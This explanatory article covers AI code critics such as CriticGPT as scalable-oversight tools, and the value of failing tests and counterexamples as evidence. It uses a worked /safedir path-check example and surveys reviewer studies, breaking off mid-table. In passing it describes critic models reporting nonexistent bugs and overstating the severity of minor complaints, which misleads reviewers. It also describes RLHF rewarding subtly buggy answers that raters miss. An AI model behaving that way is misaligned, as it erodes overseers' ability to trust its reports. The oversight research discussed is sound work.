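# Failing tests and counterexamples as evidence in AI code critique

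## What does an AI code critic do, and what can it offer as evidence?

An AI code critic is a language model that is given a programming task and code written for it, and reports what is wrong with the code. The critique consists of one or more comments, each describing an alleged problem. Usually a person reads the critique and decides whether to act on it. The critic judges the code against its specification, meaning what the code is supposed to do, whether that is written down or only understood by the people involved.

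The best-known critic is OpenAI's CriticGPT. Its announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), includes an example in which ChatGPT was asked to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code converted the path to its full form and checked whether the resulting text started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT quoted that line and commented that the check was insecure because users could get round it with symbolic links (entries in a file system that point somewhere else) or similarly named directories. It added that `os.path.commonpath` would be safer.

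The comment correctly identifies the bug, since the path `/safedir_old/secret.txt` lies outside the permitted directory but starts with the same eight characters. The suggested repair handles similarly named directories, but it is incomplete because ChatGPT's code doesn't check where symbolic links lead, so a link inside `/safedir` would still open a file elsewhere. A reader of the comment has to work out both points alone or test them.

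### Why developers want critics

OpenAI built CriticGPT to address a weakness in how it trains its models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer, so it can only discourage errors that people notice. If a rater overlooks a bug, the buggy answer may win the comparison, and the model learns to write more code like it. OpenAI pointed out that this problem grows as models improve, because the remaining mistakes are subtler.

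Human raters sometimes miss serious problems. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the research paper on CriticGPT, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) re-examined ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless" but in which the critic claimed a problem. Contractors who reviewed these answers with the critique agreed in 24% of cases that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor lowered "flawless" ratings that much only 6% of the time. The 24% does not estimate how many buggy programs raters miss, because it covers only answers the critic flagged, and most of the tasks did not involve code.

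Researchers count critics as a form of scalable oversight, which means methods that help people judge AI output they could not judge reliably alone. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on a later OpenAI reviewer, Trębacz says that people's ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. Software companies also face this problem outside AI training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) that code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year, and that its customers complained that many proposed changes were skimmed rather than read closely.

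### How OpenAI built CriticGPT

CriticGPT is a GPT-4 model trained with RLHF in much the same way as ChatGPT. It took in a question and an answer as text. McAleese and colleagues drew nearly all of these pairs from OpenAI's own training data, kept responses in which at least half the lines were Python, and discarded everything except the largest block of code in each. The critic returned plain text in a fixed format, quoting passages from the answer and following each with a comment.

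Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into answers that ChatGPT had written, a step the team called tampering. They then described each bug as though they had caught it in code review. The team also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The team did not strictly enforce this requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

Models make plenty of bugs on their own, but a planted bug gives raters a known bug to check a critique against. The team worried that, with untouched code, contractors would struggle to check obscure claims and would fail to notice important problems that a critique left out. Many untouched answers also have no serious bug. Raters agreed with each other more often when they had a known bug to refer to, and critics trained without tampered code did much worse in the team's automated evaluations.

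The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code: three written by models, and the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, whether it contained a nitpick or a "fake problem", and how good it was overall. OpenAI trained a reward model, a second language model that predicts the contractors' overall rankings. It then used proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the critic to write critiques that scored higher with the reward model.

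One choice remained for the moment of use. Longer critiques caught more bugs and also made more false claims. The team therefore added a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, that turns this trade-off into a setting. It forces the critic to begin by quoting some part of the code, samples four continuations, keeps the two with the best reward-model scores, and forces a further quotation onto each. Four rounds yield 28 candidate critiques (four in the first round and eight in each of the others). The procedure picks the candidate with the highest value of:

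*reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages*

A larger modifier favours critiques with more comments. The standard version of CriticGPT quoted four passages on average.

CriticGPT read text and wrote critiques without attaching tests, and it was rewarded based on people's opinions of written critiques. It caught more planted bugs than the contractors who wrote competing critiques, even though they were free to run the code. Because this result concerns written criticism, it provides a baseline for judging what tests add but cannot measure their effect.

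### False reports and what they cost

A hallucinated bug is a problem that the critic reports but the code does not have. For example, it would be a hallucination to warn that the `/safedir` function crashes on a relative path such as `notes.txt`, because the function first converts every path to its full form. A nitpick is a complaint that may be true but is too small to matter to the task. CriticGPT came close to a nitpick in the longer version of its `/safedir` critique when it objected that the function opens files only for reading. The task had not asked for write access, and McAleese and colleagues concede that the critic overstated the severity of its lesser complaints.

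Hallucinated bugs can be hard to recognise. The same paper reprints CriticGPT's comments on an encryption function, and the researchers warn in the caption that at least one comment is a hallucinated bug, but they don't say which. A reader who doesn't know the encryption library has no quick way to tell which comments are wrong.

Precision and recall describe how a critic performs overall. Precision is the share of reported bugs that are real, and recall is the share of real bugs that the critic reports. If a program has eight bugs and a critic reports ten problems, of which six are real and distinct, the critic's precision is 60% and its recall is 75%.

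Raising one of these tends to lower the other, and people who deploy reviewers mostly protect precision. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, propose fixing a floor for precision and then measuring how much recall survives. With a floor of 80%, engineers meet at most one false alarm for every four real bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a written account of OpenAI's reviewer, weigh the costs directly. They want findings that maximise:

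*P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm*

Evidence can help most directly by reducing the time needed to check each comment. In an invented example, a real bug caught early saves 60 minutes, a false alarm wastes 20 minutes, and 30% of a critic's comments are correct. If each comment takes 10 minutes to check, the average comment loses the team 6 minutes (18 − 10 − 14), and the team would do better to switch the critic off. If evidence cuts checking to 2 minutes, the average comment saves 2 minutes, even though the critic is no more accurate.

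### From an assertion to a test

A critic can support a claim in several ways, which differ in how much the reader must take on trust. The weakest is a bare assertion, such as "this path check is insecure". At best, the reader learns where to look but still has to repeat the search for the flaw.

A critic that explains a bug also describes how it works. CriticGPT's actual comment on `/safedir` does this by naming symbolic links and similar directory names as ways to gain access. A reader can check the reasoning for gaps. But a critic can explain a nonexistent bug just as fluently, as the encryption comments show.

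A critic's claim is easier to check when it names a specific input. For example, if the critic claims that the function will accept `/safedir_old/secret.txt`, a reader can trace that input through the code by hand and see whether the claim is true. An allowed input on which the code gives a wrong result is a counterexample.

A failing test puts the input and the expected result into a form that a computer can run. For the `/safedir` function, in the Python testing tool pytest, three lines are enough:

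```python
def test_refuses_similarly_named_directory():
    with pytest.raises(FileAccessError):
        get_file_object("/safedir_old/secret.txt")
```

The function signals refusal by raising `FileAccessError`. ChatGPT's code never raises it for this path, so the test fails for anyone who runs it.

Something must still establish that refusal was the right result, and whatever does so is called an oracle. Here the oracle is the sentence in the task about files outside the directory. For a new sorting routine, it might be an older routine that everybody trusts. Crashes need no special oracle, because a crash is wrong in almost any program. For other bugs, the expected result may be mistaken. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore call it a "weak catch" when a test merely fails and a "strong catch" when it also ought to fail. A strong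 catch is a valid failing test, meaning its input is allowed, its expected result is right, and its failure shows a real bug.

One person or model can write an explanation and another can turn it into a test. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), a language model converts selected comments by human reviewers into runnable tests. When a test does not behave as required, a coding agent uses the error messages to revise the test.

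The strongest evidence draws on two versions of the program: a test that fails on the new code and passes on the old. Suppose an earlier `/safedir` function had used `os.path.commonpath`, and a colleague then replaced it with the check on how the path starts. The pytest example would pass before the change and fail after it, which ties the fault to the change. Harman and colleagues define such a test, *t*, for a revision *R* by three conditions:

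*t* passes on the parent of *R*; *t* fails on *R*; the oracle for *t* on *R* is "fail"

A computer can check the first two conditions, but the engineer often has to judge the third. Becker and colleagues contacted engineers at Meta about 41 tests that met the first two and asked whether the change in behaviour was intended. The engineers confirmed that eight of the tests had revealed real bugs.

This kind of evidence isn't available for new functionality. Harman and colleagues imagine a change that adds a method for computing the distance to a supplier, with a bug that makes some distances negative. A test of that method can't build on the old program, which doesn't have the method, but it can still be a valid failing test. The same is true of the real `/safedir` function, since ChatGPT wrote it from scratch and the earlier version is imaginary.

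### What critics of 2025 and 2026 can read and run

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code, and McAleese and colleagues listed among its limitations that it could not handle multiple files or navigate a repository, the full collection of files in a software project. OpenAI's later reviewer, trained as part of the models gpt-5-codex and gpt-5.1-codex-max, can search a whole repository and run code. Trębacz and colleagues contrast it with CriticGPT, which they call unsuitable for practical deployment. They found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when given both abilities, and that dedicated training improved the results further. This is the developer's own evaluation, and it added the two abilities together, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from running the code.

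By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests (proposed changes to a project) a day. Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This rate roughly indicates how many comments were worth making, since people fix nitpicks too.

Anthropic's product works similarly. Its documentation, *Code Review*, describes several agents that read a change in the context of the full codebase, followed by a step that checks each suspected bug against the code's actual behaviour. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but this figure leaves out wrong findings that nobody marked. A separate feature runs a larger group of agents in a cloud sandbox, an isolated computing environment. According to Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview*, every finding is independently reproduced and verified.

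The developer still receives mostly prose. An ultrareview finding includes a file location and an explanation. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide for teams that run Codex reviews on their own systems, uses a format that gives each finding a title, body text, a confidence score, a priority, and a file and line range. The format has no field for a test or an input and doesn't allow extra fields, so a reproducer (an input or script that makes the failure happen again on another machine) could only go in the body text.

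Anthropic lets teams require more evidence by setting a minimum standard in an instruction file. Its example is a rule that any claim about behaviour must cite a file and line in the source. The reader then knows which code to inspect, but still has no input to run.

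## What does a failing test prove, and what must the reader still judge?

To call a piece of code correct is to make a claim about every input it may receive. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, write such a claim in two parts:

*for every input x: if H(x) is true, then P(x) is true*

Code is correct if it gives the right result on every input that its specification allows. A counterexample is an allowed input on which the code gives a wrong result. One counterexample refutes the claim that the code is correct, however many other inputs the code handles well. An input that the specification doesn't allow can't refute that claim. For example, if a square-root function is specified only for numbers from zero upwards, a nonsensical answer for −4 doesn't show that the function is incorrect.

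Sinha and colleagues use programming contest problems, for which a computer can check both *H(x)* and *P(x)*. Each problem states exact limits on its input, so a short script can check whether *H(x)* holds. To check *P(x)*, the computer runs the suspect program and a trusted solution on the same input and compares their outputs. This comparison works only when each input has a single right answer, so they left out problems that accept several.

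Contest software can check a failing test by running a script that validates the input and a second, trusted program that gives the correct output. Code reviewers seldom have either, so they have to judge for themselves whether the input is valid and the expected output is correct.

### Four checks

A failing test establishes that, on one run, the code's result for some input differed from the result written into the test. Before a reader can treat that as a counterexample, four questions need an answer:

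1. Is the input allowed?
2. Is the expected result right?
3. Does the failure repeat?
4. Does the code cause the failure, rather than the test's setup?

The first two follow from the formula. If the input is not allowed, *H(x)* is false. If the expected result is wrong, the code's failure to match it is not evidence about *P(x)*.

The other two arise because real programs respond to more than the values a caller passes in. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, counts as a stimulus anything that can change a system's observable behaviour, including its configuration, the contents of its database and the state of its devices. When a failure appears on one run and vanishes on the next, the test has recorded only part of the real input. The missing part might be the time of day, or which of two parallel tasks finished first. The bug may still be real,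 but the reader doesn't yet have its counterexample. Repeating the test is an easy way to rule out chance. A test that fails at random in one run out of 20 will fail three times in a row only once in 8,000 attempts, if the runs are independent.

The fourth question matters because a test is itself code and relies on other software to run. Becker and colleagues reviewed 600 failing tests by hand at Meta and collected the recurring causes of false alarms. Some came from the test's surroundings, such as a failed test runner or a web server that was down. Others came from broken mocks, the stand-ins that a test substitutes for parts of a program such as a database. A further group belongs under the second question, because the tests checked for details that were only one way of writing the program, such as a fixed order for a list of key-value pairs or a set number of calls to some function.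 The team treated signs of an unstable test as only weak evidence of a false alarm.

### The `/safedir` function, worked through

CriticGPT's comment on the `/safedir` function shows how the checks go in practice. These are the lines of ChatGPT's code that matter, slightly shortened:

```python
absolute_file_path = os.path.abspath(path)
absolute_safe_dir = os.path.abspath("/safedir")
if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir):
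    raise FileAccessError("Access ... is not allowed.")
try:
    return open(absolute_file_path, "r")
except FileNotFoundError:
    print("File not found.")
    return None
```

The warning about similarly named directories becomes a test much like the earlier one, here with a neighbouring directory called `/safedir2`:

```python
def test_refuses_neighbouring_directory():
    with pytest.raises(FileAccessError):
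        get_file_object("/safedir2/secret.txt")
```

This test passes only if the call raises `FileAccessError`. The path is already absolute and normalized, so `abspath` returns it unchanged. `startswith` compares characters, and the first eight characters of `/safedir2/secret.txt` are `/safedir`, so the function skips the refusal and tries to open the file. The caller gets the file if it exists; otherwise the function prints "File not found." and returns `None`. It doesn't raise `FileAccessError` in either case, so pytest marks the test as failed with the message `DID NOT RAISE`.

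A reader can answer the four questions without following any of that. The task is to write a function that takes a path as a string, with no further conditions, so the input is allowed. The task also requires that files outside `/safedir` stay out of reach, and `/safedir2` is a different directory, so the function should reject the path. Running the test again gives the same failure. To check the setup, the reader can swap in `/etc/passwd`, a path unrelated to `/safedir`. The function rejects it and the test passes, which confirms that the test can distinguish a rejected path from an accepted one.

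To confirm CriticGPT's original comment, the reader would have to know how `startswith` treats two directory names that begin with the same characters. With the test, the reader only has to read one sentence of the task and notice that the two names differ.

The task requires the function to refuse but doesn't specify how. The expected exception, `FileAccessError`, comes from ChatGPT's code, which describes it as the exception for attempts to reach a file outside the permitted directory. A test that required Python's built-in `PermissionError` would fail even on a correct version of this function. On a machine with no `/safedir2/secret.txt`, a strict reader could also object that the function has exposed nothing. Creating the file first answers the objection, because the function then returns it open and ready to read, but this adds a few lines of setup, any of which could go wrong.

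### A wrong test fails in the same way

Suppose a critic misreads the task and believes that the function should serve only files that sit directly in `/safedir`, with everything in subdirectories off limits. It might attach this test:

```python
def test_refuses_subdirectory():
    with pytest.raises(FileAccessError):
        get_file_object("/safedir/subdir/myfile.txt")
```

The test fails with the same `DID NOT RAISE` message as the first test. Its expected result is wrong, because a file in a subdirectory of `/safedir` is inside `/safedir`, though the input is allowed, the failure repeats every time, and the setup is correct. ChatGPT's own usage example opens this same path. A developer who trusted the test could make it pass by changing the function to refuse legitimate files, which would introduce a real bug.

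The developer can't tell the two tests apart by running them again, but trying a repair helps a little. If the developer replaces `startswith` with a proper comparison of directories, the first test passes and the second still fails. That is a reason to recheck the second test, although a test for a different, genuine bug would also keep failing.

In Meta's terms, both `/safedir` tests are weak catches because they fail, but only the first is also a strong catch, because it ought to fail. Becker and colleagues call a test like the second a "strictly weak" catch and attribute its failure to a bug in the test. In the formal definition by Harman and colleagues, the oracle determines only whether the test ought to have failed, so a test that fails because of a forbidden input or a broken mock is also a strictly weak catch. A computer can recognise a weak catch by running the test, but recognising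 a strong one requires knowing what the code is for.

### Crashes, wrong values and the oracle problem

The difficulty of obtaining that knowledge is called the oracle problem. Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. They define an oracle as a rule that accepts or rejects what a program does, and they measure it against an imaginary "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer. Outside trivial cases, they add, nobody can know the ground truth. A real oracle can fall short of it in two ways:

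- An oracle is *sound* if every behaviour it accepts is right. An unsound oracle misses bugs.
- An oracle is *complete* if it accepts every behaviour that is right. An incomplete oracle raises false alarms.

The danger for someone who receives a failing test is that the test may be incomplete and reject behaviour that the task permits, as the subdirectory test does. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* concludes that an oracle is a tool for reaching a decision and will sometimes lead to the wrong decision.

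Crashes are easy to judge because almost no program is supposed to crash. Researchers call the rule that rejects crashes and similar failures the implicit oracle, because it needs no specification of the particular program. It is close to complete but very far from sound, since it accepts every wrong value that a program returns without crashing. When ChatGPT's function is run on `/safedir2/secret.txt`, it returns either a file or `None`, and the implicit oracle accepts both. Harman and colleagues note that tests relying on this oracle can find only a restricted class of bugs, though highly egregious ones.

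When a test crashes the code, the reader must still judge whether the crash is a bug. A function that averages a list of numbers may crash on an empty list, which is a bug only if callers are allowed to pass one. Some apparent crashes are deliberate. The `/safedir` function refuses `/etc/passwd` by raising an exception, as the task requires, and that exception will halt the program unless the caller handles it. Becker and colleagues' list of false alarms includes tests that ran into a "not implemented" exception, which an engineer had almost certainly added to mark an unfinished method.

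A wrong value looks like any other value, so the reader needs an independent source for the right one. A written specification or an earlier version of the program may supply it. Sometimes it is enough to check a known relationship between results, which is called metamorphic testing. For example, `/safedir/notes.txt` and `/safedir/./notes.txt` are two spellings of the same path, so if a function accepted one and refused the other, the reader would know that at least one of the answers was wrong without having to decide which.

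When these sources run out, a person has to decide. Barr and colleagues describe that person as drawing on informal specifications, expectations, norms and knowledge of the field. Two people can draw on them and disagree. A critic could, for instance, turn CriticGPT's complaint about read-only access into a test:

```python
def test_file_is_writable():
    assert get_file_object("/safedir/notes.txt").writable()
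```

On a machine without that file, the function returns `None` and the test stops with an error, because `None` has no `writable` method. This failure comes from the setup. Once the reader creates the file, the test fails again, this time because the file is open for reading only. The reader must then decide whether the task required writing. The task description says "a File object" and doesn't mention writing, so most people would assume that reading is enough. But someone who needed to save changes might have assumed the function would allow it.

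Harman and colleagues accept that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's, and their working solution is to let the author of the change decide. They also show that a correct judgment about a test failure can later become wrong. In their example, a function cannot handle a null (missing) value, and a test fails whenever another part of the program passes null to that function. An engineer later rewrites the function to handle null sensibly. After that, the unchanged test's failures are false alarms.

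### When no test fails

A valid failing test proves that the code has a bug, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the code is correct. Dijkstra (1970) gave the classic argument for this in *Notes on Structured Programming*. His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers, and he asked how anyone could know that it worked. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, would have taken more than 10,000 years, even at some tens of microseconds each. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, but every one had to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones users would need.

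Dijkstra concluded that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. In the formula, a failing test needs only one *x*, while correctness covers every *x*. He thought a convincing case for correctness had to come from reasoning about the program's internal structure.

Dijkstra's remark is a little too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, points out that a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input if the number of inputs is finite. A function of a single byte has only 256 possible inputs. The essay adds that tests also rule out bugs on the particular inputs they cover.

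Even that holds only if the oracle is sound. Harman and colleagues give the example of a shop database in which every new product should start with an empty list of suppliers. Their first test checks the list with Python's `not`, which returns true for both an empty list and `None`. If a bug leaves the field as `None`, the test triggers the bug but still passes. The improved test checks that the value is not `None` and that its length is zero.

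Anyone repairing the `/safedir` function could likewise mistake a passing test for proof of a complete fix. CriticGPT's incomplete repair passes the `/safedir2` test because that test doesn't involve a symbolic link.

If a critic reports no failing test, the code may therefore be correct, or the critic may have tried the wrong inputs. This uncertainty grows with the size of the program. Dijkstra estimated that if each of *N* components is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly *pᴺ*. If finding no failing test justified 99% confidence in each of 100 functions, the chance that all 100 were correct would be about 37%.

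## How well do people catch bugs with critiques that carry no test?

To measure what a test adds to a critique, researchers need to know how well people catch bugs when the critique has no test. They usually measure this by planting a flaw and counting how often reviewers find it with and without a critic's comments.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment of this kind, run at OpenAI with summaries of stories and articles instead of code. The researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and asked others to list everything wrong with them. Some reviewers also saw eight critiques written by a language model. Those reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for reviewers without help. Each figure has a standard error of about five points.

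The extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest. The people who planted the flaws judged 71% of assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted reviewers. The average number of valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with assistance. Across the whole experiment, which also included summaries without a deliberate flaw, the largest gains were in minor errors, but assisted reviewers also found more of the serious ones.

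The method rests on the assumption that checking a criticism is easier than coming up with it, and Saunders and colleagues gave bugs in code as their example. The assumption is reasonable for a summary, since the reader can check the disputed point against the original text. A claim about code can be harder to check, because the reader may have to work out what the program would do.

### CriticGPT and the contractors

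McAleese and colleagues applied the method to code with CriticGPT, whose critiques contained no tests. Their reviewers were contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and they reported a median of five years' Python experience. They spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review and could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks. They declined only 4% of tasks, mostly because a task was broken or not in English.

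Some contractors wrote a critique from scratch. Others started from a form prefilled with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. Contractors then rated the finished critiques without knowing who or what had written them, and nobody rated their own work.

The team used two sets of faulty code. One contained bugs planted by contractors, and the other contained ChatGPT's mistakes, taken from answers that an earlier rater had given a low score and a clear explanation. ChatGPT's mistakes were less severe and, unsurprisingly, easier for people to find, since a person had already found each one. The planted bugs were a harder test, but they differed from the errors that models usually make.

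CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT prompted to act as a critic both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker results mainly to their writing fewer comments, but also to gaps in their knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries, and to the difficulty of some bugs. They accept that some people could surely beat the models.

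The margin was smaller on ChatGPT's natural mistakes:

| Comparison | Share won by the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT as critic | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A tie counts as half a win. Most researchers report 95% intervals, which would be nearly twice as wide here, but all three would still lie above 50%.

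### What a 60% preference means

In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The figure is how often another contractor preferred the assisted critique overall, not the share of bugs that assisted people caught or how many more they caught than others. Raters had instructions to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks, and style counted too. A critique could therefore win by explaining the same bug more clearly.

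The preference rate is a poor measure of the catch rate, as two invented cases show. Suppose assisted and unassisted reviewers examine the same 100 buggy programs and find the same 70 bugs. If raters prefer the assisted critique for 60 programs because it reads better, the preference rate is 60%, even though assistance caught no additional bugs. Now suppose the assisted reviewers find those 70 bugs and 20 more. If raters prefer the assisted critique for the 20 programs where only it found the bug, and split evenly on the other 80, the preference rate is again 60%.

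The ratings for comprehensiveness are a better measure of how well people catch bugs, because they record whether a critique missed any clear and severe problem. By this measure, contractors did substantially better with CriticGPT than without it, but no better than CriticGPT alone. McAleese and colleagues likewise report that teams of contractors and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone. Adding a person reduced the number of false reports.

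### More comments, more bugs, more false alarms

McAleese and colleagues measured CriticGPT's trade-off between catching real bugs and avoiding false claims. They varied the length setting of its search procedure so that it commented on an average of two, three, four or five passages. The trade-off also appeared across models, with those that reported more nonexistent bugs tending to catch more real ones.

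Contractors working with CriticGPT partly avoided this trade-off. Their critiques contained fewer spurious problems than equally comprehensive critiques from CriticGPT alone, whatever its length setting. They still contained more than the critiques of unassisted contractors. The assisted contractors evidently deleted some of CriticGPT's false comments and let others through, even though they could run the code. OpenAI acknowledges that its trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated bug.

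Nobody knows which balance is best for training a model. To find out, McAleese and colleagues would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings at each setting and train a model on each, which they considered too expensive. They instead assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training data, but note that this could be wrong because critics might replace some human biases with new, more consistent ones.

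### When raters agree

All these results depend on contractors' judgement. Contractors agreed most on whether a critique had named a particular planted bug, which they could check against a written description. They agreed less on whether a critique contained nitpicks or was comprehensive. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially when the critiques were of ordinary low-rated ChatGPT answers that came with no careful description of the bug.

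CriticGPT's lead on planted bugs is therefore stronger evidence than the preference rates. The disagreement also matters for everyday code review, where nobody describes the true bug to the reader. Two reviewers who doubt a comment can judge it only by its wording and their own reading of the code, unless one of them writes a test. A test supplied with the comment would at least let both examine the same input and result.

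### Professional developers with an AI review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, measured catch rates directly. They analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, who averaged 11.4 years of programming experience. The developers reviewed small Java or Python programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, in which the researchers had planted 48 issues in total. The developers could run the programs and some basic tests.

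The developers did a third of the reviews without help. They started another third from a review that GPT-4 wrote in response to a one-sentence request. They started the rest from a list that correctly named every planted issue, which the researchers passed off as the work of an AI.

Developers found a median of 50% of the planted issues, whether they worked alone or started from GPT-4's review. GPT-4's reviews already identified 42% of the issues on average, so the developers who started from them added very little. Those developers commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for developers working alone, and they tended to stay near the lines GPT-4 had picked out.

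One bug GPT-4 missed was in a program that converts numbers between formats. The program used base 8 for hexadecimal numbers instead of base 16, so given 255, it would return 377 when the right answer is FF. Anyone who tried that input and knew the expected result would have noticed the bug, but a developer focused on GPT-4's comments had less reason to try it.

With the complete list, developers usually reported every planted issue, so they were willing to accept correct comments, and the problem with GPT-4's reviews was mostly that they missed issues. But the complete list didn't make developers more confident in their reviews. It also didn't save time, because they still had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. A test might reduce that checking.

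They also accepted most of the issues GPT-4 listed, an average of 7.1 of the 8.8 in each review. Many of these were minor. Two outside developers rated severity on a scale from 1 to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2 and the additional issues from GPT-4 an average of 1.6.

The 50% figure covers more than bugs. Most of the planted issues, 78% in Java and 64% in Python, concerned things like duplicated code or poor documentation, and the rest made a program behave wrongly. The experiment was also small. Tufano and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a given issue, but their standard error is large enough that the review could plausibly have halved or doubled those odds.

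Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with CriticGPT's. A likely reason is that the two critics differed in skill relative to their readers. CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than the contractors did, so its comments pointed out bugs they would otherwise have missed. GPT-4 named slightly fewer issues than the developers found by themselves.

### Newer evidence

Few more recent trials count the bugs that assisted reviewers find. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, an October 2026 benchmark of AI code reviewers, still relies on the experiment by Tufano and colleagues when it warns against trusting AI reviews too much. It also cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained that others were wrong, unnecessary or irrelevant. The pull requests took longer to close on average.

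Other studies record what developers like or accept. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that presented an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred the first, depending on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Yet an AI review at the start narrowed the reviewers' search in the 2024 experiment. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after reviewers have submitted their own comments.

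*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), which compared ChatGPT with human reviewers on 179 pull requests, gives some support for that order. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the issues the reviewers raised, but about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful. If people and models notice such different things, a person and a model should find more issues by reviewing independently than if one starts from the other's review.

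The number of suggestions developers adopt is a poor measure of what share of bugs they catch. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that adopted suggestions from AI agents were associated with significantly larger increases in code size and complexity than those from people. A team can accept a suggestion and end up with code that is harder to maintain.

### Choosing between two contest solutions

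A reviewer may write a better critique and still reach the wrong verdict on the code. McAleese and colleagues therefore tried to measure verdicts directly, using hard programming contest problems with test suites for checking whether a solution was correct. They sampled many answers from ChatGPT and collected pairs in which one solution passed the suite and the other failed. Contractors from the same pool saw both solutions, each with a written critique, and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, this time without being able to run code.

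The contractors did slightly better with the critiques, but by an amount that chance could explain. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, with or without a critique.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that their experiment put the critic at a disadvantage. They had to sample ChatGPT many times to find problems on which people struggled to tell a right solution from a wrong one. The critic got one attempt at each solution and could not spot the bugs in them. It was also an early version, without the search procedure. The team did not study whether giving the critic much more computing power would have changed the result, but they expected the same experiment to become useful as critics improved.

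This result doesn't show that tests are needed or that they wouldn't help, because no contractor received a test to compare with the written critiques. A valid failing test for one solution would normally have settled the choice, since only one of the two had passed the suite. But a critic that can't find a bug is unlikely to write a test that exposes it. The team could have measured how well people use good evidence, whether or not the critic could produce it, by showing the contractors an input on which the wrong solution failed, along with the correct output.

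## How much better do people judge code when they are shown a concrete test?

No published trial appears to have given reviewers the same AI critique with and without a failing test. CriticGPT's results cover only prose critiques. Tufano and colleagues list earlier controlled experiments on code review, but those tested aids such as game-style scoring and tools that split a large change into smaller ones. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from experiments in which people used tests or run-time values to choose between AI-written programs, and from older experiments in which people debugged with tool-generated tests.

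### The TiCoder experiment

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) studied TiCoder, a tool that asks a programmer about tests before it shows any code. Suppose the programmer wants a function that returns true if a string consists of two sequences of lowercase letters joined by a single underscore. A language model writes candidate programs and tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. It then asks, for example, whether `text_lowercase_underscore("aa_bb_cc")` should return `True`. If the programmer says no, TiCoder discards the candidates that return `True`. It prioritizes tests that split the candidates evenly, since either answer then eliminates about half of them.

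Fifteen programmers took part in the main study, five from Microsoft and ten PhD students. Eleven had more than five years' experience with Python. They worked on three short tasks from a benchmark of beginners' problems. One was the underscore function. The others were to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, and to find the largest product of an increasing run of neighbouring numbers.

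The researchers prepared five candidate programs for each task. GPT-3.5 wrote the four faulty ones, and the correct one came from the benchmark. Participants had 15 minutes to say whether any of the programs they saw was correct and, if so, which. They could run the programs and write their own tests but not edit the code.

Every participant used three assistants, one per task:

- The plain assistant showed all five programs and no tests.
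- The pass/fail assistant first showed two tests and asked whether each should pass.
- The output assistant showed the same two inputs and asked the participant to supply the expected results.

The pass/fail and output assistants then hid any program that contradicted the participant's answers. Someone who answered correctly saw three or four programs.

| Average | Plain | Pass/fail | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
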